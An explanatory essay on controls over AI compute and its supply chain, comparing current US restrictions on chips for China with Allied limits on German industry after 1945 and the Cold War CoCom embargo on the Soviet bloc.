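# Sector-wide and targeted controls on the technology behind AI computing power

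## How AI computing power is made, and how a state can restrict it

AI computing power, or AI compute, consists of specialised chips and the data centres built from them, which developers use to train and run AI models. Since 2019 the United States and several of its allies have restricted China's access to the chips and to the machines that make them, and China has responded by restricting minerals that the chip industry needs. States have repeatedly tried since 1945 to hold back a rival's industry or armed forces by limiting what the rival may make or buy. Some have used sector-wide controls, which restrict most of an industry's goods, services or production with few exceptions, and others have used targeted controls, which restrict named items, uses or users and leave the rest of the industry's trade open.

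Most of these goods are dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same computer-controlled machine tools, for example, make parts for Iskander missiles and for golf clubs (Alekseev and Lin, 2025, *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*). A state that imposes a restriction (the controlling state) therefore nearly always hurts civilian customers in the target state, as well as its own exporters.

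Governments apply these controls to AI compute because it is physical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, contrasts it with data, algorithms and trained models, which are harder to govern. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A government can withhold advanced chips by refusing a licence. Officials can also count a chip's operations, which gives them a rough measure of what its owner can do with it.

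### From design software to a rented data centre

Nvidia designs chips for AI data centres, such as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, but owns no factory that could make them. Its engineers describe the circuit in code, and design software turns the code into a physical layout, checks the timing of signals and simulates the chip before manufacturing begins. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and a software division of Germany's Siemens sell most of these programs. AMD, Google and China's Huawei design competing AI chips.

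The factory starts with a polished disc of silicon, often from a Japanese supplier such as Shin-Etsu or SUMCO, and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, another Japanese speciality. A lithography machine then uses light to print one layer of the pattern. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it leads two Japanese makers, Nikon and Canon, in DUV. A factory without EUV can still print quite fine features by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light, but this adds steps and produces more faulty chips.

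After each exposure, other machines etch away the unprotected material, deposit new films and inspect the result. The cycle repeats dozens of times over months. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate the market for this equipment. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, counts toolmaking among the few parts of the chip industry in which American companies still do advanced manufacturing themselves. Factories in Asia make most of the chips.

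A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's leading AI processors, with Samsung and Intel some way behind. China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

An AI processor computes faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a common base with thousands of very short connections. TSMC also leads in packaging, and its packaging lines have at times limited the supply of AI chips more than its wafer production has.

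Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the packaged chips in servers. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google link thousands of those servers in a data centre and rent them out by the hour. A laboratory in one country can therefore rent chips in another without owning them or bringing them across a border.

Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that they depend on inputs that few suppliers make and that a target state cannot soon replace. But no single country holds all of them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the United States needed commitments from other countries when it acted against China in 2022 because the supply chain was fragmented (CNAS, 2023). Without such commitments, the target state may find an equivalent product from a supplier outside the control, which is known as foreign availability.

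### The legal tools

Most of the terms used to describe these controls come from American law. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, each with a number and a technical description. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090, with performance thresholds determining which products are covered. Exporters must apply for a licence to send a listed item to a restricted destination.

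The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat applications. They may judge each on its merits or apply a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant can show good reason for an exception. The government can also impose a requirement by letter. In April 2025, as Triolo recounts, it told Nvidia, AMD and Intel that chips they had been free to sell to China now needed licences, with a presumption of denial.

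Two other kinds of rule cover sales that lists of controlled items miss. An end-use rule requires a licence for an otherwise uncontrolled product if the seller knows it will be used for a particular activity, such as building a supercomputer. An end-user rule does the same for particular customers. The best known is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom sellers may send controlled goods only under licence. By Triolo's count, the department has added over a thousand Chinese firms to it since 2022. A listing is not always a ban, since Washington has granted some licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC.

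Export law ordinarily covers goods that leave the controlling state's territory. The foreign direct product rule also extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. A Taiwanese foundry that uses American equipment may therefore need US permission to ship chips made in Taiwan to a Chinese customer. The rule has a wide reach because of how chips are produced. According to a legal note, *United States Announces Export Controls*, every high-end chip in 2022 had some direct or indirect connection to the United States, and China had no domestic substitutes of equal quality.

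Governments can also restrict investment. Many screen foreign purchases of their own companies. Limits on outbound investment are newer, and restrict the capital and expertise that a country's own investors can put into a rival's industry. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the administration was preparing such limits for investments that export controls would not cover (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He also said that firms taking subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a $52 billion programme for American chipmaking, may not make investments in China that harm US security. That condition is an industrial control, which restricts production or investment rather than exports. Caps on a defeated country's factories are another example.

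All of these tools depend on knowing where a product goes after its sale. Ansari points out that the chip controls rely on the ability to check who is using a chip, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent capacity, but do not provide that ability.

### Five dimensions of breadth

A government makes at least five separate choices when it drafts a control, though people often describe the control as simply broad or narrow. It chooses which items, uses, users and destinations to cover. It also chooses the control's depth, meaning whether it covers only the finished product or also components, production tools and services.

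The American rule of October 2022 on chips for China shows that a control can cover a narrow range of items and still apply to a whole country. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, an address given five days after the rule came out, called it "carefully tailored" and said it covered advanced chipmaking tools, the most advanced chips and supercomputing. These are a small part of the semiconductor trade, but the rule applied to all of China rather than to a list of suspect firms.

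| Dimension | What the government decides | The rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Which goods, by technical description | Narrow: the most advanced chips, supercomputing equipment and advanced chipmaking tools |
| Uses | Which purposes need a licence | Any purpose for the listed chips; supercomputers and advanced chip factories for many unlisted goods |
| Users | Which customers | Broad: civilian as well as military buyers |
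| Destinations | Which territory, and whose exports to it | Broad: all of China, including some goods made in third countries |
| Depth | Product, component, tool or service | Deep: finished chips, the machines that make them, and the work of individual people |

The last entry in the table is a rule on "U.S. persons" that drew much attention at the time. Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that the rule covered citizens and green card holders, among others, and that firms had to suspend some activities in China at once unless they obtained an exemption. An engineer covered by the rule could now need a licence to advise a Chinese factory, even if no machine was supplied.

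How deeply a control reaches can matter more than which product it covers. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop Western firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Dresser France, the French subsidiary of a Texas company, had a contract for 21 compressors worth $18–20 million, and the French government instructed it to deliver. As Kierzkowski (1988) recounts in *Strategic Trade, Embargoes, and Imperfect Competition*, Washington then barred the subsidiary from receiving American technology and services. The parent company cut off the technical data it had been sending by telephone and satellite, and Dresser France came to a halt. Kierzkowski concluded that withholding services might well prove more punishing than withholding goods. The same may be true today of rented computing power and remote maintenance of chipmaking machines.

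### The case for a small yard

The argument for targeted controls is that restricting a few inputs achieves most of the effect. Sullivan cited the Pareto principle, guessing that 80 percent of American success would depend on 20 percent of technologies. A month later he adopted a phrase that think tanks had used for years, "small yard, high fence". The yard is the set of controlled technologies, and the fence is the severity of the restrictions. Sullivan added that chokepoints had to be inside the yard.

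Trade theory partly supports this. In Kierzkowski's account of the standard model of competitive markets, a state under embargo loses at most what it gained from trade, and less if other countries can supply it instead. The harm is limited because the model assumes that factories can switch products at no cost. An embargo does severe harm only when replacing the lost imports takes time and money, for instance because the target has to build an industry from nothing. Those conditions fit an EUV machine far better than a basic memory chip.

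Alekseev and Lin turn the same intuition into a formula for the tax that a government should put on exports of a dual-use good. In their simplest two-country model, and leaving aside the usual gains from moving world prices, the security part of the tax is roughly

(λM − D) / ε

M is the share of each dollar of sales that serves the foreign military, either directly or through other products. D is the share that returns in imports, raising prices for the exporting country's own consumers. The weight λ is how much the government values military advantage relative to household consumption. The elasticity ε measures how readily foreign buyers switch to another source when the price rises. In the two economists' illustration of American chip exports to China, 20 cents of each dollar go to the Chinese military and 10 cents return to the United States in electronics. The ideal tax is then positive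 if λ exceeds one half. But if China can easily substitute its own chips, ε is large and the ideal tax shrinks towards zero. If a government can choose only between free trade and a ban, the ban is better when the ideal tax is high enough.

Alekseev and Lin fit a larger version of the model to a possible conflict between the United States and China. In this version, American export policy does much more damage if the whole Western coalition joins in, and reshipping through third countries halves the impact of trade policy. These results rest on rough guesses about existing weapons stocks, so their direction is more reliable than their size. They are consistent with War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023). After Washington acted alone in October 2022, the article advised aligning controls with other producing countries at the most important chokepoints.

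CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) explains that before 2022, the United States withheld technology if it had a likely military use or if the sale would erode an American advantage in fields with military applications. Officials thought it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead. In a speech, Sullivan discarded this "sliding scale" for advanced chips and called for "as large of a lead as possible". Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, called the speech a "transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

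The two formulas are hard to reconcile. Officials who aim to stay two generations ahead know where to stop, whereas officials who want the largest possible lead always have a reason to restrict another item. Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China and a firm critic of the controls, argues that the yard has grown to include most of the semiconductor supply chain. He notes that the October 2022 rule counted 14- and 16-nanometre logic chips as advanced when leading producers had already moved on to 7 and 5. This is a fair objection to the word "advanced" but a weaker one to the policy, because a government that wants a wide lead has good reason to set its threshold below the frontier.

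### The case that no good is strategic in itself

The opposing argument took shape in the early Cold War, when Western governments had to decide what to sell to the Soviet bloc. One of its clearest statements is a 1951 paper from the CIA's files, *An Analytical Framework for a Study of Economic Warfare*. The argument starts from the gains from trade. A country imports what would cost it more to make at home, so every import frees labour, land and machines for other uses, which may be military.

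If the West bans rifle sales to a rival bloc but still sells it cotton, the bloc can make rifles with the resources it would have used to grow cotton. After some delay, it may have more rifles than it would ever have bought. Restricting only the goods closest to the weapon does not solve this problem, because weapons also depend on goods further up the supply chain. Making military aircraft requires machine tools, which need steel, which needs cobalt, and the cobalt miners need food. A long enough shortage of any of these would reduce aircraft production, unless the target found a way around it.

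On this view, a product's strategic value depends mainly on the real cost to the target of replacing it, and little on whether it looks military. Førland (1993), in *The History of Economic Warfare*, reports that economists reached the same conclusion: the most strategic item is the one that the adversary finds relatively most expensive to produce. An earlier article, *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (Førland 1991), added a second condition, that the good must contribute at least indirectly to military potential. This condition excludes very little. The only plainly harmless goods the 1951 paper could list were things like face powder and rubber balloons, and in both world wars lists of forbidden goods grew until they covered almost everything. During the Korean War, according to Dobson, the US Commerce Department in effect treated all goods as strategic and favoured a complete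 embargo regardless of the cost to the West.

The CIA paper conceded that an embargo on goods of above-average strategic value does more damage per unit than an indiscriminate one. The indiscriminate kind was attractive partly because officials would not have to work out which alloys matter and then police the distinction. The paper also conceded that the choice of which goods to cut off depends on the time frame. If the target has a year's supply of cobalt, cutting off cobalt achieves nothing for a year, and in a short war the finished weapon matters more than the ore.

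The sector-wide argument, applied to chips, would be that free imports of ordinary chips weaken a control on advanced chips alone, because they let China concentrate its own engineers and factories on advanced ones. How much they weaken it depends on how easily those resources can move from ordinary to advanced chips. This shift is harder than one from cotton to rifles, because much of the equipment in an older chip factory cannot produce a modern AI processor. But some of the same DUV machines can be used for both, so the argument still has some force.

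The two camps are closer than they sound, since both judge a good by what it would cost to replace. The 1951 paper dismissed the search for indispensable "bottleneck" goods as futile, because a country can nearly always make a substitute at some price. But it also acknowledged that Western technology embodied more than a century of development and that losing it might have staggering consequences for the bloc. A chokepoint in the modern sense is a good that depends on such hard-to-replace technology. Official lists of dual-use goods seem to follow a similar logic. Alekseev and Lin found that the share of a good's sales going to the military explained 35 percent of the variation in which goods appear on the lists, while a measure that also included indirect military sales and how hard the good is to replace explained 85 percent. The camps still disagree about how quickly a target state can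 shift its resources, and how much ordinary trade the controlling state is willing to give up to prevent that.

### Three yardsticks

Baldwin (2000) complained in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy* that scholars had no common understanding of what success means. He proposed asking how effective an instrument is likely to be, for which goals and targets, at what cost, and compared with what alternative. Three measures adapted from those questions make it possible to compare limits on German steel in the 1940s with licences for AI chips in the 2020s.

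One way to judge a control is by lead time, the number of years by which the target trails the controlling state in a technology, or by quantity denied, the amount of a good that the target went without. In either case, the control's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. A country that is five years behind under an embargo might have been four years behind without one. In *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, Broadberry and Harrison (2025) draw on three centuries of cases and warn that cause and effect are difficult to establish because so much else changes during a conflict.

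The drawbacks for the controlling state are somewhat easier to see. They include lost sales and the research those sales would have funded, the expense of enforcement, quarrels with allies, and retaliation. Baldwin's question about alternatives also applies, since a control can work and still be a poor use of money and goodwill. In Alekseev and Lin's model, industrial policy at home has five times the impact of trade policy, because most defence production is domestic.

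The remaining test is how long the effect lasted. Target states stockpile, smuggle, find other suppliers and build their own industries, sometimes before the restriction begins. Broadberry and Harrison found such adaptation almost everywhere, but they caution against treating a weakened restriction as useless, because countermeasures are costly too. The effect can also reverse, because a control may give a target state's manufacturers customers they could never win from better foreign competitors. Triolo believes this has already happened with China's makers of chip tools, some of which now compete with American firms outside China.

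## Allied limits on German industry after 1945

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed the country and decided what its factories could make. In most later cases, a state restricted its own exports instead. At the Potsdam conference that summer, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed to disarm German industry and take surplus machinery as reparations. They also agreed that Germans should live no better than the average European outside Britain and the Soviet Union.

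A draft of the Potsdam terms in US State Department files already combined sector limits with bans on particular products. The Allies would cut the metals, chemicals and machinery industries to the minimum a peacetime economy needed, and eliminate "selected key items" within them.

### The plan of March 1946

Economists and officials from the four powers held 64 meetings over six months to turn these principles into numbers. They produced the Level of Industry Plan, which appears in full in *A year of Potsdam, the German economy since the surrender*, compiled in 1946 by the American military government (OMGUS). The planners estimated what 66.5 million Germans would consume in 1949, added enough exports to pay for essential imports, and worked out how much steel, machinery, chemicals and electricity this would take. The Allies could remove or destroy any capacity above that level.

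The ceiling on steel was the most important, because both engineering and armaments depend on steel. The table compares the main limits with those that the United States and Britain set for their own zones 17 months later. The later figures come from the *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947), held by GHDI, an online archive of German history.

| Industry | Pre-war level, all Germany | Ceiling of March 1946, all Germany | Ceiling of August 1947, British and American zones only |
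|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 19.2 million tons (1936) | 5.8 million tons a year, from plant able to make 7.5 million | 10.7 million tons a year |
| Heavy engineering | 1,394 million marks (1938) | 432 million marks | 500 million marks |
| Machine tools | 645 million marks (1938) | 74 million marks | 170 million marks |
| Private cars | 245,000 (1936) | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Basic chemicals | 100 percent (1936) | 40 percent | About the pre-war level |

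The planners expected these cuts to reduce overall German industry, apart from building, to 50 or 55 percent of its 1938 level. They set no limits on furniture, glass, ceramics or bicycles, and wanted as much coal as the mines could produce, including at least 45 million tons a year for export. They also cut electricity generating capacity to 9 million kilowatts, 40 percent below 1936, partly to keep metal and chemical works that might supply a war from getting the power they needed to expand.

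A separate list banned weapons, all aircraft and seagoing ships outright, along with magnesium, newly smelted aluminium, beryllium, radioactive materials, radio transmitters, heavy tractors, some heavy machine tools and hydrogen peroxide above 50 percent strength. The Allies also intended to end production of ball bearings and synthetic petrol, rubber and ammonia. But civilians needed these products, so the factories could keep running until Germany could import replacements and pay for them. The planners calculated that the replacements would take up 14 percent of the import bill, compared with 5 percent for the same goods in 1936.

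### Enforcement by occupation

The Allies could enforce the plan because they ran the country. Their officials were to measure each industry's capacity, subtract the permitted level and list the plants that Germany could lose. By August 1946 they had confirmed 156 plants in the American zone for reparations, in industries from aircraft and armaments to chemicals and oil. About 17,000 people in that zone worked to destroy, dismantle, value and ship equipment. According to a notice posted at one plant, all its machinery had become the property of the United States government.

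The Western occupiers kept much of this authority when they allowed a West German state to form in 1949. According to Hansard (1949), their reserved powers covered disarmament, related scientific research, restrictions on industry, and the right to demand information and verify it. A new Military Security Board, with an American, a British and a French commissioner, watched for any return to arms production.

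Major General James Hodges, the American commissioner, explained in OMGUS's *Information Bulletin No. 161* (1949) why the Allies wanted such a body. The Treaty of Versailles had also restricted German arms after the First World War, and Allied inspectors could go anywhere in the country. In Hodges's account, the Germans treated anything missing from the treaty's very detailed lists as permitted. They also exploited differences between the French and English texts, and the Allies were not always firm enough to refuse them. Any control based on a list of items has this weakness, because the target can look for products just outside the definitions.

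### What the limits cost the occupiers

Occupied Germany could not feed itself, and it could buy food only by exporting. By the end of June 1946 the United States had paid for and distributed about 726,000 tons of food in its zone. OMGUS put the zone's population at 17 million, so this was about 43 kilograms per person.

The plan could have made this expense permanent, because it cut the industries that had earned Germany's foreign currency. Metals, machinery and chemicals had supplied two-thirds of exports before the war. The 1946 plan limited exports of metal products to 37 percent of their 1936 level and exports of chemicals to 42 percent. The planners hoped that coal and consumer goods would fill part of the gap.

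The American and British officials who revised the plan in 1947 calculated that their two zones needed at least $2 billion of imports a year, including $1 billion to $1.25 billion of food, seed and fertiliser. In 1936 the same area had exported goods worth about $1.75 billion at 1947 prices. The original plan implied a 38 percent fall in exports for Germany as a whole. With the same fall, the two zones would have earned about $1.1 billion, roughly enough for the food, seed and fertiliser alone. Britain and the United States would have had to pay for the other $900 million or so of imports each year or let the zones go without them. This rough calculation shows why the occupiers wanted higher ceilings on German industry.

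The ceilings were only part of the cause of the deficit, and the United States would have been paying for German food in 1946 even with no limit on steel. Germany had lost about a quarter of its agricultural resources with the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, while Germans expelled from other countries were adding to its population. The four zones barely traded with one another. OMGUS described industrial production in 1946 as at "emergency levels" and expected the speed of recovery to depend on supplies of food and coal.

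### Why the Allies raised the ceilings

The planners knew their numbers could easily prove wrong. OMGUS said it would be "almost a miracle" if a compromise between four governments had no faults. The plan assumed the powers would run Germany as a single economy, but they never did. By 1947 at least 6 million more people lived in the British and American zones than in 1936, and world prices for food and raw materials had risen faster than prices for the manufactured goods Germany sold.

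American and British officials found that 5.8 million tons of steel would not support even the low level of industry that the original plan envisaged. To earn enough to make up for the limits on other industries, unrestricted ones such as ceramics would have had to export about 90 percent more than before the war, which the officials called "obviously impracticable". The revised plan left the two zones enough capacity to restore their industry to roughly its 1936 level, though for the larger population expected by 1952 this meant only about 75 percent of the 1936 level per person. Its preamble gave another reason for the revision, that the rest of Europe could not recover without German goods.

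The officials did not reopen the banned list in the same way. They left the arrangements for ball bearings and synthetic ammonia, rubber and petrol unchanged. Aluminium, magnesium, beryllium and vanadium also remained forbidden, although the occupiers paused the removal of plants in those industries pending a review.

By 1949 the Western powers wanted West Germany as a partner. They had spent heavily on its recovery, and OMGUS's *Information Bulletin No. 160* (1949) concluded that the occupation authorities must not let it slacken. In November the three High Commissioners, who had replaced the military governors, signed the Petersberg Agreement with Chancellor Konrad Adenauer. According to GHDI's *The Petersberg Agreement* (1949), they took 11 synthetic oil and rubber plants and seven steelworks off the reparations list and stopped all dismantling in Berlin. A CBS broadcast of the time, preserved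 in *Adenauer Negotiates Greater Sovereignty for West Germany* (2017), cited economists who thought this would save about 50,000 jobs. West German yards could again build ocean-going cargo ships, within limits on size and speed. Steel output still had a ceiling, now 11.1 million tons a year, and dismantled plants could reopen only with the Military Security Board's permission.

That ceiling became much weaker in April 1951. Under the British Foreign Office's *Agreement Concerning Industrial Controls* (1951), the High Commission would allow extra steel wherever it helped the "defence effort", by which the three governments now meant the defence of the West. They still wanted to prevent Germany from rearming independently.

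### Separating the ceilings, the bans and the occupation

The original ceilings probably reduced German steel output very little. Planners set them for 1949, but the Americans and British replaced them in August 1947, while other shortages were still limiting production. Dismantling had a more definite effect, because a factory stripped of its machines could not resume production when coal became available. Even under the revised plan, the two governments intended to remove about 35 percent of heavy machinery capacity in their zones. But they were also collecting reparations, and would probably have removed some plant even if industrial disarmament had not been a goal.

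The bans lasted longer, though some were eased. By 1951 the Western powers had replaced those on synthetic petrol, synthetic rubber and precision ball bearings with a rule that firms needed a licence to add capacity. They had taken newly smelted aluminium off the prohibited list but kept weapons, military vehicles, aircraft and magnesium on it. They had also lowered the threshold for hydrogen peroxide, which can power rockets and submarines, from 50 percent to 37 percent, making the restriction stricter.

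The three governments had also added electronics to the list, forbidding German firms to make magnetrons, which generate the signal in a radar set, as well as memory valves and certain germanium and silicon rectifiers, early relatives of the parts in a modern chip. Most of the goods that stayed on the list had few civilian customers in 1951, so the bans cost the occupiers little to maintain. The goods removed were ones an ordinary economy would otherwise have to import. This fits the argument of the early Cold War economists that a restriction does harm in proportion to the cost of replacing the good, but here part of that cost fell on the states imposing the restriction.

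The bans' effect on rearmament is harder to show, because the occupation would have prevented rearmament anyway. The Allies had disbanded the German armed forces, demolished explosives works and taken charge of foreign trade, and until 1949 there was no German government to order weapons. The Treaty of Versailles offers an imperfect comparison. It also had lists and inspectors, but Allied troops occupied only the Rhineland, and Germany kept its own government and army. The lists failed then, which suggests that the occupation was the main reason Germany did not rearm after 1945. The later bans may still have kept German firms out of civilian fields close to weapons, such as aircraft engines and radar electronics, though nobody can say how far those firms would have got without them.

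### Proposals for a treaty on AI chips

Some researchers now propose an agreement between governments to restrict AI computing power. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, believe that advanced AI is likely to end in human extinction unless governments intervene. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by two of the institute's staff, Barnett and Scher (2025), calls for the world to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI development everywhere. Controlling specialised chips would be one of the main ways to do this. The paper leaves open which chips governments would need to monitor after a halt, and how to be sure that nobody was using known chips in breach of it.

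Ansari surveys several related proposals. Belfield suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, alongside an international AI agency. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registers, licences and a built-in hardware limit on the number of operations a chip may perform. These schemes mostly track chips or restrict their use. A cap on production would go further than these schemes or the current US rules on whose chips a foundry may make.

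The occupiers began with a census of factories. A treaty body could do the same fairly easily, because so few plants can make advanced AI chips. Getting inside them would be harder. The Allies entered German factories by right of conquest, whereas a treaty body would need governments to keep admitting foreign inspectors to some of their most closely guarded industrial sites.

Remote monitoring could replace some of these visits. Ansari reports that researchers have considered using electricity consumption to check whether a chip factory has shut down, and that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. But inspectors cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by electricity use alone, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Meters inside the chips could count operations directly. Researchers whom Ansari cites expect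 these meters to take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread enough. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case an agreement would need more signatories.

A treaty capping chip production would also divide the costs differently. The occupiers paid for much of Germany's lost output, and they could raise the ceilings whenever this became too expensive. Governments that signed a treaty would be limiting their own companies, and each would have to trust that its rivals were doing the same. Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would delay the benefits of AI and be hard to implement.

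Ansari's survey recommends holding governance hardware to a standard like that of nuclear inspections, under which tampering leaves evidence but does not have to be impossible. Other governments would know about a breach but would still have to agree on a response, whereas the occupiers of 1946 could dismantle an offending factory.

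## The Western embargo on computers and microelectronics for the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

From 1949 the Western powers tried to hold back Soviet industry by restricting what their own companies sold. They could not remove machines from Soviet factories, as the Allies could in Germany in 1946. In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc.

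Most NATO countries and Japan took part in CoCom, and their officials met regularly in Paris. It was never based on a treaty, because some governments did not want to draw attention to their discrimination against communist countries. Its lists covered computers and software, telecommunications, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment (Lind and Mastanduno, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Texas National Security Review, 2025). A related committee, ChinCom, restricted sales to China.

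### Lists that widened and narrowed

When the Korean War began, American officials wanted to weaken the whole Soviet "war economy", and they pressed the other members to restrict far more than military goods. By the later 1950s they cared more about keeping the alliance united and largely accepted the shorter lists their partners preferred. In the 1960s the embargo focused on goods of military significance, and Lind and Mastanduno think it worked reasonably well in those years.

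In the 1970s, as relations with the Soviet Union improved, members used exceptions more often. A government could ask to sell a controlled item by showing that it no longer had military importance or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. Requests rose into the thousands each year, and as the United States requested more exceptions, its partners did too. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings. The sale probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles.

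The lists widened again after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Some of the invading units drove trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western companies had helped equip when officials considered that equipment non-strategic. The United States urged its partners to tighten restrictions even on personal computers with common commercial uses. The Reagan administration then proposed a longer list of "military critical technologies", according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and wanted universities to reduce Soviet access to American research.

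### The Bucy Report and the shift to know-how

Before that second widening, the Pentagon had asked a task force of industrialists and officials to study how technology exports affected American defence. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led it, and Intel's Gordon Moore served on its semiconductor group. The task force's findings appeared in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually known as the Bucy Report.

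Separate groups studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and all four concluded that know-how in design and manufacturing mattered far more than finished products. A country that learns to design and build computers, instead of just buying one, can make as many as it likes and improve on them, and the seller cannot take the knowledge back.

The groups ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. Complete factories delivered ready to run and licences that included a lot of teaching ranked highest. Sales brochures, trade exhibits and products sold without maintenance manuals ranked lowest. Machinery fell in between, but the task force singled out what it called keystone equipment, meaning a machine that completes a production line and allows the factory to use the line fully. If everything else on the line is general-purpose, the one specialised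 machine determines whether the factory can make a strategic product. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine would fit this definition today.

Bucy's task force considered lead time "extremely perishable". It argued that when two countries are both improving a technology in small steps, the follower will gradually catch up whatever the leader does about exports, because the leader has to work out each step for itself while the follower can also use what has become common knowledge. Export controls can then delay the follower only for a limited time. But if the leader has jumped to a new method that few people understand, keeping the essential details secret can preserve its lead for much longer. The task force therefore expected export controls to work best in technologies that were changing fast.

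The task force's recommendations would have made the embargo narrower and stricter. It wanted CoCom to shorten its list drastically so that officials could concentrate on factory sales, training and keystone equipment. The US export control office was receiving more than 200 licence requests a day, and only about a tenth of them concerned communist countries. The task force doubted buyers' promises not to use a product for military purposes, and preferred to judge the product by what it could do. The United States later applied a similar test when it set numerical speed limits for exported computers. The task force also recommended that the United States stop sharing strategic know-how with any CoCom member that let a critical technology through to a communist country.

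The Pentagon acted mainly on the advice about know-how. In the late 1970s it drew up a Military Critical Technologies List organised around 15 broad areas, including software, computer networking and sensors. Civilian and military factories use the same know-how, so focusing on it blurred the line between them and gave officials reasons to control more. Bucy's task force had encouraged this by warning that even commercial computers would make the Soviet Union better prepared to exploit advanced technology, an argument that applies to almost any computer. In 1984 the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that, the Economist remarked, could be bought "by anybody at a thousand different places".

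### How Soviet industry got hold of Western technology

The Soviet government got around the embargo in several ways. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes scientific agreements with the West, legal purchases of advanced goods that nobody had thought to control, and espionage. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had set up a technology section, Directorate T, in 1963.

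Much of the evidence comes from a source code-named Farewell inside Directorate T. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), his papers contributed to the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). That report describes two programmes. In one, Soviet weapons designers requested particular documents and samples, and the Military Industrial Commission assigned the requests to the intelligence services and other collectors. In the other, trade officials and intelligence officers bought production machinery in bulk, often through Western middlemen.

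IBM's mainframe computers were among the targets. In the mid-1970s the Soviet radio ministry asked for technical documents on several models of the IBM 370, none older than 1974, and the commission gave the job to the KGB. Soviet engineers copied the 370's architecture and functions in their own series of computers, called Ryad. According to the department, they also copied most of their integrated circuits from Western ones, and one microprocessor was a modified Intel 8080A with the equivalent of Intel's part number. Copies of Texas Instruments circuits had been in Soviet weapons since the mid-1970s.

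To produce these chips, Soviet industry acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and early 1980s, some of them subject to export controls and some not. Its illegal purchases in one year included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 diffusion furnaces and 10 mask aligners. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries to disguise such deals. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers, which were made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation and were useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on the way.

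This can be reconciled with the belief of Bucy's task force that taking a product apart rarely revealed how to make it. The task force was talking about current methods of design and production, and a copied chip is already some years old when the copy appears. The Department of Defense expected copying to become much harder once engineers had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections in each circuit. But the task force was wrong to suppose that product sales mattered little, because an older chip could still be good enough for a weapon. The department judged that the Soviet Union had reached an adequate level in nearly all important military technologies.

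### Estimates of the lead

Officials and advisers gave several figures for the West's advantage. Lind and Mastanduno cite one published in 1978 by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work and had served on Bucy's task force. *Balancing the National Interest* gave another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* (1987).

| Published | Who made the estimate | Lead over the Soviet Union | What the figure covers |
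|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Maurice Mountain | 2 to 5 years | American lead in electronics, to which controls contributed |
| 1985 | Department of Defense | 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, 4 to 6 years by 1985 | Western lead in microelectronics |
| 1987 | Committee of the National Academies | 5 to 10 years | General technological advantage of the United States and its allies |

Mountain's figure for 1978 is less than half the lead the department later claimed for the mid-1970s, and the two are hard to reconcile. They may differ partly because they compare different things, since a gap in years can refer to laboratory samples, factory output or the chips inside weapons. The department's figure also covers the whole West, including Japan, although Lind and Mastanduno describe it as an American lead.

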